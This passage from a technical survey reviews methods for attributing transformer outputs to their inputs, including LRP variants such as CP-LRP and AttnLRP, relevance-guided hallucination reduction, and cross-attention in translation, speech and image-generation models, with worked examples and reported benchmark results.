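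Inconsistent names make other comparisons harder to interpret. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists several closely related methods, including Grad-SAM, which weights self-attention maps by class gradients, and GMAR, which combines gradient weighting with rollout. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes studies that multiply cross-attention by its gradient to locate objects and call the result Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues give the same name to a baseline that uses only the last attention layer and performs much worse than their own methods.

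*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts gradient-weighted attention to models that write text about images. It takes gradients from the loss on selected output tokens and combines only the last few layers. Attention that supports an answer lowers the loss, so its gradient is negative. Unless the sign is reversed before negative values are discarded, the map will show the connections that made the answer less likely.

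## Layer-wise relevance propagation through attention

Gradient-weighted maps trace relevance from one attention layer to the next and leave out the feed-forward blocks in between. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes those blocks because it distributes the output score backwards through every layer to the tokens or patches. Chefer and colleagues used LRP scores in their 2020 method and replaced them with attention weights a year later. Other researchers kept LRP and wrote new rules for attention, but they disagree about whether the attention weights should receive relevance.

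### Conservation and the ε-rule

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to show how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. Its main principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, the output score f:

Σ_i R_i (lower layer) = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = f

In a linear layer, input x_i contributes w_ji x_i to unit j, whose value is z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i. The ε-rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

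R_i = Σ_j [w_ji x_i / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] R_j

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the two units are z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, and the output is f = z₁ + 2z₂ = 6. Ignoring ε, the rule gives these scores:

| Unit | Value | Relevance | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Relevance sent to x₁ | Relevance sent to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
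| z₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 and −2 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | | 6 | | 8 | −2 |

Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 8, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2, so the LRP scores equal the leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two are equal in any purely linear network.

The ε limits the relevance scores when a unit's contributions nearly cancel. If x₁ and x₂ contributed 3 and −2.99 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they would receive 300 and −299 without ε. With ε = 0.1, they receive about 27.3 and −27.2, which add up to only 0.09 because ε absorbs the rest. In practice ε is usually much smaller and absorbs almost nothing. A layer's bias (its constant term) also absorbs relevance, since it adds to z_j but isn't part of the input.

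An activation function in a feed-forward block has one input and one output, so LRP passes relevance through it unchanged. This amounts to approximating the function with a straight line, as DecompX does, and it has the same weakness when one token switches a unit off.

### Products, softmax and normalisation

Voita and colleagues adapted LRP to the transformer in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) to measure the relevance of individual heads. They could stop the backward pass at the encoder layer they were studying. In 2021, they continued the pass back to the tokens to compare how much the source sentence and the translation so far contributed. Relevance then has to pass through every attention layer, where the ε-rule no longer works as intended.

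The first difficulty is the product O = AV, because both the attention weights A and the values V depend on the input. For example, a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give an output of 2. If we treat either factor as a fixed coefficient, the other receives all the relevance, 2. If we apply the rule to both, they receive a total of 4, twice the relevance being distributed.

The softmax is also difficult because it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. Some early versions of LRP still passed all the relevance back to the inputs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that an input of exactly zero can then receive relevance, and the next application of the ε-rule divides by that zero. They asked a language model how high an expedition had climbed on Everest in 1922. With these rules, the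 relevance values reached about ±10¹⁵, and the heat maps looked like random noise.

Layer normalisation can make relevance vanish. Multiplying each input by its gradient is a simple form of LRP, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how much relevance it carries through a normalisation layer. The fraction is

c / (c + variance)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a c of 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance remains. Making all the entries of a vector 1% larger hardly changes the normalised vector, and the sum of inputs times gradients measures exactly this kind of change.

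### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues avoid these problems by treating some quantities as constants when they compute the explanation. Their method is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It holds A fixed, which makes the attention step linear in the values, and then applies the ordinary rule:

R(V_jp) = Σ_i [A_ij V_jp / O_ip] R(O_ip)

Here p indexes the entries of a value vector. Queries and keys receive no relevance. The method also holds the standard deviation in layer normalisation fixed, as GlobEnc and the other decomposition methods do. To implement it, one blocks gradients through these quantities and then multiplies inputs by gradients as usual, so an explanation takes a single backward pass. Earlier work treated LSTM gates similarly, and MambaLRP later extended LRP to state-space models.

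For the three-word classifier, CP-LRP returns each word's attention weight times its score, and these contributions add up to the output.

To test the method, Ali and colleagues started with a text made up of "unknown" symbols and restored the real tokens in order of relevance. The table shows the area under the curve for the probability of the correct class, where higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotions in tweets |
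|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.554 |
| General method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 |
| Input × gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Only attention weights held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Only normalisation held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both held constant (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement over input × gradient came from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone, which holds the attention weights constant, helped slightly on two datasets and made results slightly worse on IMDb. It mattered more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured how much the output changed. On SST-2, adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule reduced this measure from 1.78 to 1.56.

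Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in a public DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs and collected the relevance of people's names. Male and female names had similar distributions overall, but the names that pushed most strongly towards a positive classification were common Western male ones, such as "barry" and "coen". The names "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the most negative. The scores don't show the reason for these differences, and in film reviews "coen" may stand for two admired directors rather than for a kind of name.

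### Sending relevance through the softmax

Like the decomposition methods that hold A constant, CP-LRP gives a word no credit for redirecting attention. Achtibat and colleagues therefore send relevance through the attention weights as well. Their method, AttnLRP, first divides the relevance of each output entry among the products A_ij V_jp in proportion to their size, and then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value:

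R(A_ij) = Σ_p [A_ij V_jp / (2 O_ip)] R(O_ip)

The values receive the same total relevance as the attention weights. This equal split gives each factor its Shapley value, because setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero.

The next step takes relevance from the weights back to the scores before the softmax, Z = QKᵀ/√d:

R(Z_ij) = Z_ij [R(A_ij) − A_ij Σ_k R(A_ik)]

This rule comes from a linear approximation of the softmax around the actual scores. The subtraction reflects how raising one token's weight lowers the others. The total relevance of the scores can differ from that of the weights, and Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias term. Finally, each score Z_ij is a sum of products of query and key entries, so AttnLRP divides its relevance among these products and again splits each share equally between query and key.

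In the three-word classifier, suppose the scores before the softmax are 1.92, 1.41 and 1.00, which produce the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Word | Through the value | At the attention weight | At the score before the softmax | Through the key | AttnLRP total | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Third | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.59 | −0.80 |

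The query receives the remaining 0.09. The first word now has a small positive score, as it does in a leave-one-out test. The relevance of the words and the query adds up to 0.08, but the output is −0.2. The difference of −0.28 is assigned to the hidden bias, so AttnLRP conserves relevance only if we count this share, which no token receives.

AttnLRP handles normalisation the same way as CP-LRP. For vision transformers, it replaces the ε-rule in linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and so makes the relevance maps less noisy.

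### Results for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on an image classifier (ViT-B-16) and three language models. The table's first three columns give the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant parts first and one for removing the most relevant parts first. A larger area is better. The last two columns give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the text.

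| Method | ViT, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, IMDb | Llama 2-7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
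| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the highest score in every column, tied with gradient-weighted rollout in the last. But on the image classifier, nearly all of its advantage came from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. Sending relevance through the softmax added only 0.13. The language models provide better evidence for the softmax rule, because both LRP methods used the ε-rule there. The gap was largest on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to choose which of its feed-forward networks process each token.

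The question-answering columns measure plausibility, since the model may also use words outside the marked answer. The results also depend on the measure used. When Achtibat and colleagues compared all the positively scored tokens with the answer, the overlap on Mixtral was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for gradient-weighted rollout, but 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. In the Everest example, AttnLRP gave the correct number the highest score, while CP-LRP gave a lot of relevance to the start marker, a common attention sink.

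The backward pass also assigns relevance to units inside the network. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues searched for feed-forward units that had helped it continue "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". One unit, in layer 17, responded to texts about cold weather. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a unit linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The experiment shows that these units can change the output, but amplifying a unit far beyond its normal range may have effects that the unit never has in ordinary use.

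Arras and colleagues provide more independent evidence with the comparison in which a form of LRP did better than ALTI-Logit on Llama 3 models. One possible reason is that this form of LRP traces the output of feed-forward blocks back to tokens, while ALTI-Logit does not. Arras and colleagues note that the early transformer versions of LRP didn't do this either, including that of Ali and colleagues, which used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

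### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector to each token's embedding. Many recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP loses relevance when it ignores these encodings.

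When the network's input is the sum of a position vector P and a word vector E, the ε-rule divides the relevance of each entry in proportion to P and E. If the position contributes 1 and the word 3 to an entry with a relevance of 8, the position receives 2 and the word 6. For rotary encoding, the method gives the rotation half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to each rotated query and key, separately in every layer. It then adds the positive parts of the word relevance and of the position relevance from all layers into one score per token.

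Bakish and colleagues prove that their propagation rules conserve relevance. But the last step discards negative values, so the final scores no longer add up to the output and can't show evidence against that output.

The method was tested on Llama models by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. One measure was the area under the output curve. Another was the error, which is the difference between the model's output on the partial text and its output on the full text.

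| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position relevance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, adding tokens, area (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 2-7B, adding tokens, error (lower is better) | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, adding tokens, error | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, removing tokens, error | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice, adding tokens, area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |

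The combined scores were usually better than AttnLRP's, though often only slightly. Bakish and colleagues report a 51.41% improvement on Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the position-only scores. The full method reduced the error by 39%. On the image model DeiT, the full method was better in all the tests that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in half of those that removed the most relevant patches first.

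Position relevance alone did almost as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign that positions carry an important signal. The rule for rotary encoding may partly explain this. It assigns half of a query's or key's relevance to the rotation, even at position 0, where the angle is zero and the rotation changes nothing. A word that matters because of its meaning will therefore also receive position relevance.

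### Equivalent networks with different scores

You et al. object to AttnLRP's equal split because it violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Their example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. A network can multiply either the first two inputs first or the last two first, and the equal split gives different attributions for the two orders.

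| Scores | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first network, x₃ and the product x₁x₂ receive 12 each, and the product's 12 is then split equally, giving x₁ and x₂ 6 each. The second network groups x₂ with x₃ instead, so x₁ receives 12 and x₂ and x₃ receive 6 each. The scores of x₁ and x₃ are therefore swapped, even though the two networks have identical outputs and gradients.

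LRP's defenders could reply that an explanation should follow the steps a network takes, and these networks take different steps. That is reasonable for explanations of internal units, but harder to accept for input scores, since the order of two multiplications doesn't affect which inputs mattered. The flaw can also be avoided here by treating the whole product as one step. The rule of Achtibat et al. for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, so each input would get 8. You et al. similarly suggest propagating relevance through larger blocks of a transformer's attention computation at once.

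To test the problem in a trained network, You and colleagues used attention without a softmax, for which (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. Two small networks with the same weights classified handwritten digits and differed only in the order of these multiplications. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. The correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so an attribution method can give equivalent networks the same scores and still be inaccurate. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this reordering, and they claim only that standard attention may have the same flaw.

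### CP-LRP, AttnLRP and leave-one-out

The second objection is that AttnLRP's softmax rule extends the slope at the current scores far beyond the range in which the softmax is roughly linear. Suppose two tokens have equal scores of 10 before the softmax and have values of 1 and 0. Each has a weight of 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Reducing the first token's score from 10 to 0 would lower the output by almost 0.5. AttnLRP assigns that score a relevance of 1.25 and the other −1.25, because it extends the slope over a distance of 10.

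You et al. tested whether this matters by comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. They used BERT models trained on film reviews and computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time. The last two columns show the difference between the removal curves for the least and most relevant tokens; higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDb | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDb |
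|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on the short SST reviews, but on IMDb the two methods agreed with it almost equally well. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in insertion and deletion tests, but it did so only on SST, and only by a small margin.

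They also switched off the softmax rule in only some layers. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when these were the middle and later layers. On SST, the largest gains from switching it off in a single layer came around layers 6 and 10. In earlier layers, the AttnLRP rules could be more helpful. A mixed method might therefore track leave-one-out better than either rule used throughout.

This counts against AttnLRP only to the extent that leave-one-out is the right target, and the removal tests suggest that it often isn't. On IMDb, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gave a result of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, and leave-one-out gives low scores to words whose evidence appears elsewhere in the review. Its low correlation with both LRP methods on IMDb may reflect this weakness more than errors in LRP. The SST result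 is harder to dismiss, because leave-one-out did nearly as well as CP-LRP in the removal test there. You et al. acknowledge that masking produces unusual inputs and that they studied only BERT and small examples.

The choice of method therefore seems to depend on the model. CP-LRP is simpler and did about as well on BERT, while AttnLRP did clearly better on Llama 2 and Mixtral in its developers' tests.

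### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Relevance scores can also guide a model while it produces its answer. Language models that accept images or sound sometimes hallucinate, describing things that are not there. Allouche and Keshet (2026) report in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* that this often happens when the model relies too little on the image or sound and too much on the text. They measure this balance by using AttnLRP to calculate the image or sound tokens' share of the total relevance across all tokens.

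Their method, called LIME but unrelated to the older explanation method of that name, adds small adjustments to the keys and values in every layer. For each new word, it starts from zero and improves the adjustments in seven steps by minimising

L = L_rel + λ L_KL

L_rel falls when image or sound tokens receive a larger share of the relevance. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the originals, and λ scales this term. The method discards the adjustments after each word and never changes the model's weights.

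The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. POPE consists of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, and CHAIR checks whether the objects mentioned in a description are in the picture.

| Measure | Original model | With LIME | With MemVR, a rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, average accuracy (MSCOCO images) | 79.8% | 87.9% | 86.9% |
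| CHAIR, sentences with an invented object | 52.0% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| CHAIR, invented share of all objects mentioned | 15.8% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| CHAIR, recall of objects in the picture | 75.2% | 72.0% | 80.8% |

LIME reduced hallucination, but its descriptions left out more of the objects in the picture. MemVR had the same share of invented objects and much better recall. But on two Qwen models, LIME both reduced hallucination and raised recall. On yes-or-no questions about sound, it raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.2% to 63.4% on one set and from 50.1% to 53.1% on the hardest set, which is still close to guessing.

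In LLaVA, the image's share of the relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17, as expected, since the method optimises for it. Allouche and Keshet argue that LIME can only redistribute relevance because LRP conserves the total. However, AttnLRP's softmax rule lets a bias term absorb some of it. The share of image relevance inside the box around the object in question also rose, from 0.27 to 0.35, which is more informative because the method had no access to the boxes. A version given the object's location reached 0.37.

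Measuring hallucination rates doesn't require the relevance scores to be accurate, so the lower rates are useful evidence that the scores carry information the model can use. They are weaker evidence that each token's score is faithful, because any adjustment that makes the model rely more on the image might help. Running the same optimisation with plain gradients in place of AttnLRP would test whether the improvement comes from AttnLRP's scores or just from greater reliance on the image. LIME also slows generation, because each new word requires several optimisation steps and each step must differentiate through the relevance calculation.

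## Cross-attention as evidence in translation, speech and image generation

Cross-attention weights look more like an explanation than any other attention weights. In a translation model, each row of weights links one output word to the positions of the source sentence, so it seems to show where the word came from. In models that write about images, the weight on an image region scales what cross-attention takes from it, as *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out. Removing a heavily weighted region should therefore tend to change the output more than removing a lightly weighted one.

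The encoder weakens this connection by mixing context into each position, so a weight on the third position is partly a weight on other words. The decoder also uses the words it has already produced. After "ladies and", a model translating into English hardly needs the source sentence to continue with "gentlemen", but its cross-attention weights still add up to 1.

### Alignment and explanation in translation

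A word alignment records which source word corresponds to which word of the translation, while an explanation identifies the inputs that led the model to choose a word. If a model translates "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" as "ladies and gentlemen", the correct alignment links "gentlemen" to "Kollegen", but the model may have chosen "gentlemen" mainly because of "ladies and". An attention map with little weight on "Kollegen" would then be a poor alignment but could still be a correct explanation.

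Attention is often a poor guide to word alignment. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes Koehn and Knowles, who found in 2017 that attention and alignment can "dramatically diverge". *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example from the plots of Bahdanau and colleagues, where "said" has nearly equal weights for "dit" and the full stop.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, looked for a pattern in such errors. They trained a six-layer German-English transformer and compared its cross-attention with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. When they linked each output word to the source token with the largest weight, the best layer had an error rate of 47.7%, the figure Kobayashi and colleagues had reported. In 60.6% of the errors, the largest weight fell on the end-of-sentence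 marker or the final full stop.

These end tokens work like attention sinks. The marker's value vectors had almost zero length, so a head that attended to it took almost nothing from the source. The residual connection still carried forward the decoder's own vector, which held information about the translation so far. In one of five training runs, the full stop played this role instead of the marker.

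To measure reliance on each context, the researchers added slight noise to the embeddings of either the source or the translation so far, and recorded how much the next word's probability varied. In one example, "gentlemen" and "by" depended heavily on the preceding English words, of which "ladies" and "begin" were the most influential as measured by gradients. Across the test set, 49.1% of adpositions (words such as "by" and "for") gave more than half of their attention to an end token, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. This makes sense because a model can often guess a preposition from the preceding words but can rarely guess a number.

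Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded that cross-attention largely explains the model's predictions, even though it fails as a word alignment. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that attention to the end tokens indicates how little the model is using the source. It doesn't show that the weights on ordinary source words rank those words by influence. To interpret the attention to the end tokens, a reader would also need to know that their value vectors are nearly zero, which a heat map doesn't show.

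Ignoring the weights on end tokens reduced the alignment error rate to 39.3%, so the remaining weights do contain information about alignment. But this correction makes the attention map a worse explanation of the model, because it also removes the evidence that the model was relying on its own previous words.

### Measuring the source's share

Because the weights in each row always add up to 1, they can't directly show how much a prediction depends on the source as a whole. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps total relevance constant. For the t-th word of a translation,

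R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

where the prefix is the part of the translation that already exists. Some relevance passes from the decoder to the encoder at every cross-attention layer, and the method traces it back to the source words. The first word has no prefix, so its source share is 1.

The researchers trained English-French models and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation got longer and dropped sharply when the model produced the end-of-sentence marker. The researchers then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source share fell at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long.

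This result may help explain hallucinated translations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source. One suspected cause is exposure bias. During training the model continues only correct prefixes, but in use it continues its own, which may contain errors. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by scoring whole translations the model generates, and Wang and Sennrich had found that it reduces hallucination. In Voita and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way had the highest source share when given random prefixes. More training data also increased the source share. The results fit the exposure-bias account, but the study didn't compare actual hallucinations with good translations.

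The exact shares depend on the propagation rules. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because heat maps that included negative ones looked unreasonable to them, which is a judgement of plausibility. They also used a type of softmax rule that Achtibat and colleagues later found to be unstable.

The choice of rules may also explain why the source's end-of-sentence marker contributed more than any other source token in this study, even though Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that its value vectors were almost zero. Relevance that passes through the softmax can include the marker's effect of drawing attention away from other words, which a measure based on value vectors can't capture. The studies also used different language pairs, which may contribute to the difference.

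### ALTI+ and hallucinated translations

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) measured the shares without LRP. Its method, ALTI+, extends ALTI's comparison of vectors to encoder-decoder models. At each cross-attention block, ALTI+ scores the contributions of the encoder's outputs and of the decoder's vector, which arrives through the residual connection. It then divides the decoder's share among the prefix tokens and the encoder's share among the source words.

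Suppose a decoder has one layer, and two encoder outputs contribute 0.3 and 0.1 while the decoder's own vector contributes 0.6. Self-attention splits the 0.6 between two prefix tokens in proportions of 0.25 and 0.75. The first encoder output consists of 0.7 of the first source word and 0.3 of the second, and the second encoder output consists of 0.4 of the first word and 0.6 of the second.

| Input | Calculation | Score |
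|---|---|---|
| First source word | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Second source word | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.15 |
| First prefix token | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Second prefix token | 0.6 × 0.75 | 0.45 |

The source's share is 0.40. In a deeper decoder, the vectors at prefix positions also contain source information from earlier layers, and ALTI+ includes this information in the source's share.

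By this measure, an encoder output took only 41% of its content from the word at its own position in a six-layer German-English model, and just over 47% in a twelve-layer multilingual model. So even when cross-attention falls on the right position, more than half of the content there may come from other words. In almost every layer, more attention to the end-of-sentence marker came with a larger contribution from the decoder's own vector. This supports the earlier finding that models use the marker to skip the source.

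To provoke hallucinations, Ferrando and colleagues inserted an "unknown" token into the prefix. They counted a translation as hallucinated if its BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. The source share dropped clearly in these cases. It was also much lower when the multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data may have an effect similar to the inserted token, but say this needs further research.

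A low source share isn't enough to identify a hallucination. Voita and colleagues found that the share also falls during ordinary translation, and a model can correctly choose "gentlemen" from the prefix. A detector would have to compare the share with the normal share for that position and type of word. Like ALTI, ALTI+ gives the same scores whichever output word is being explained.

### Cross-attention in speech models

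Speech-to-text models often use cross-attention to estimate when each word was spoken and, in live translation, to decide when to produce the next word. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested whether it shows which parts of the audio the output depends on. They used three models:

| Model | Parameters | Training audio | Tasks | Decoder layers | Heads per layer |
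|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 125 million | About 3,000 hours, English | Transcription | 6 | 8 |
| Small | 474 million | Over 150,000 hours, English and Italian | Transcription and translation | 6 | 16 |
| Large | 878 million | Same as small | Transcription and translation | 12 | 16 |

All three models have a transformer decoder and a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolutions. The input is a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy by time and frequency, with one column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder reduces every four columns to one position, so neighbouring attention weights are 40 milliseconds apart.

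For comparison, the researchers used SPES, a perturbation method. It groups similar parts of the spectrogram, sets each group to zero with probability 0.5 and measures how much the next-token distribution changes, with the previous tokens held fixed. After 20,000 repetitions, it assigns high scores to regions whose removal tends to cause large changes. A separate test did the same to the encoder's outputs, setting each to zero with probability 0.7. Cross-attention takes these outputs as input, so context mixing in the encoder shouldn't affect this comparison.

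Attention has no frequency dimension, so the researchers kept only the highest SPES score within each time window. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the attention and SPES scores, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. In the base model, individual heads had correlations with the spectrogram scores from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging attention across the heads in a layer gave a correlation of 0.11 in the first layer and 0.59 in the last. Averaging it across all heads and layers gave 0.58.

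The next table shows the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task | Model | Spectrogram | Encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | Base | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | Small | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | Large | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | Small | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian transcription | Large | 0.492 | 0.633 |
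| English to Italian | Small | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian | Large | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English | Small | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian to English | Large | 0.544 | 0.573 |

(The large model's encoder-output values for the two Italian-audio tasks may be swapped. The 0.633 is well above the best single layer for that task, at 0.553, while the 0.573 is below the best layer for its task, at 0.619.)

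Papi and colleagues report that cross-attention captures about 50% of input relevance, or 49–63% across models and tasks, and at best 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's outputs. These percentages are the correlations in the table multiplied by 100, so they don't measure the share of relevance that attention captures. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for, here 24–40% for the spectrogram and 27–57% for the encoder's outputs, but this isn't a share of relevance either. The results show moderate to fairly strong agreement between attention and relevance.

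The higher correlations with the encoder's outputs suggest that context mixing causes some of the disagreement. However, the two sets of reference scores also differ in what the method removes, how often, and whether it must discard frequency information. On development data, averaging the spectrogram scores over frequency and time instead of taking the maximum reduced the correlation from 0.57 to 0.46, a large change for a processing choice.

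### What the speech comparison may miss

Papi and colleagues call SPES a silver reference because nobody knows the true relevance scores. The out-of-distribution objection applies to SPES, since it sets about half of each spectrogram to zero. It also measures only the size of a change, not whether a sound supported the word. The researchers rescaled the scores because their size varied widely between output tokens, so the comparison shows which moments mattered most for a word but not how much the word depended on the audio rather than on previous words.

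They also ran a deletion test on the base model, measuring how quickly the transcript got worse. Cross-attention scored 41.2, SPES without frequency information scored 52.9, and full SPES scored 91.3, where higher is better. Attention did worse than SPES even when both could rank only moments in time. The much larger gap to full SPES comes mainly from the missing frequency information, which no cross-attention map of this kind could provide. The test is somewhat favourable to SPES, since the test and SPES both set parts of the spectrogram to zero.

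Attention takes far less time to compute than SPES, though. On one graphics card, the base model took about 2.5 minutes to transcribe the test set, which includes computing the attention weights, while SPES took about 27 hours.

One can get a timestamp from cross-attention by finding the position with the most weight and converting it to a time. In these models, a peak 30 positions after the start corresponds to about 1.2 seconds. But the encoder's output at that position may contain information from earlier or later sounds. Each convolution in the Conformer covers 31 positions, or about 1.24 seconds, which is longer than most spoken words. The attention peak also may not mark when the speaker said a word if the model predicts that word mainly from the preceding text.

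Some systems take timestamps from a single head or layer. Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging over heads and layers may be more reliable, because the averages agreed better with SPES. However, they didn't measure timestamp accuracy, and greater faithfulness need not improve it. A timestamp marks when a word is spoken, but if a model recognises an unclear word from the sounds before and after it, a faithful map should highlight those sounds too. Word boundaries marked by people would therefore be a better test of timestamps than agreement with SPES.

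### Locating words in generated images

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a prompt. Cross-attention brings in the prompt, with queries from positions in the unfinished image and keys and values from the prompt's tokens. Each row of weights shows how one image position distributes its attention among the words. A map for a word such as "monkey" shows the weight that every position gives to that word.

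Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these weights into one map per word for Stable Diffusion. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every head's map to the size of the image and adds them up over heads, layers and denoising steps:

D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y)

where F_k(x, y) is one enlarged map's weight for word k at image position (x, y). To turn the result into an object mask, they kept the positions that reached a set fraction of the map's highest value.

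Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and marked the objects by hand. With a threshold of 0.4, the maps for nouns had a mean overlap of 60.7% with these masks. Marking the whole image gave 21.1%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained for segmentation, reached 71.6%. Human raters judged maps for other kinds of words, such as verbs and adjectives, and gave average ratings between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5, which Tang and colleagues present as evidence of plausibility.

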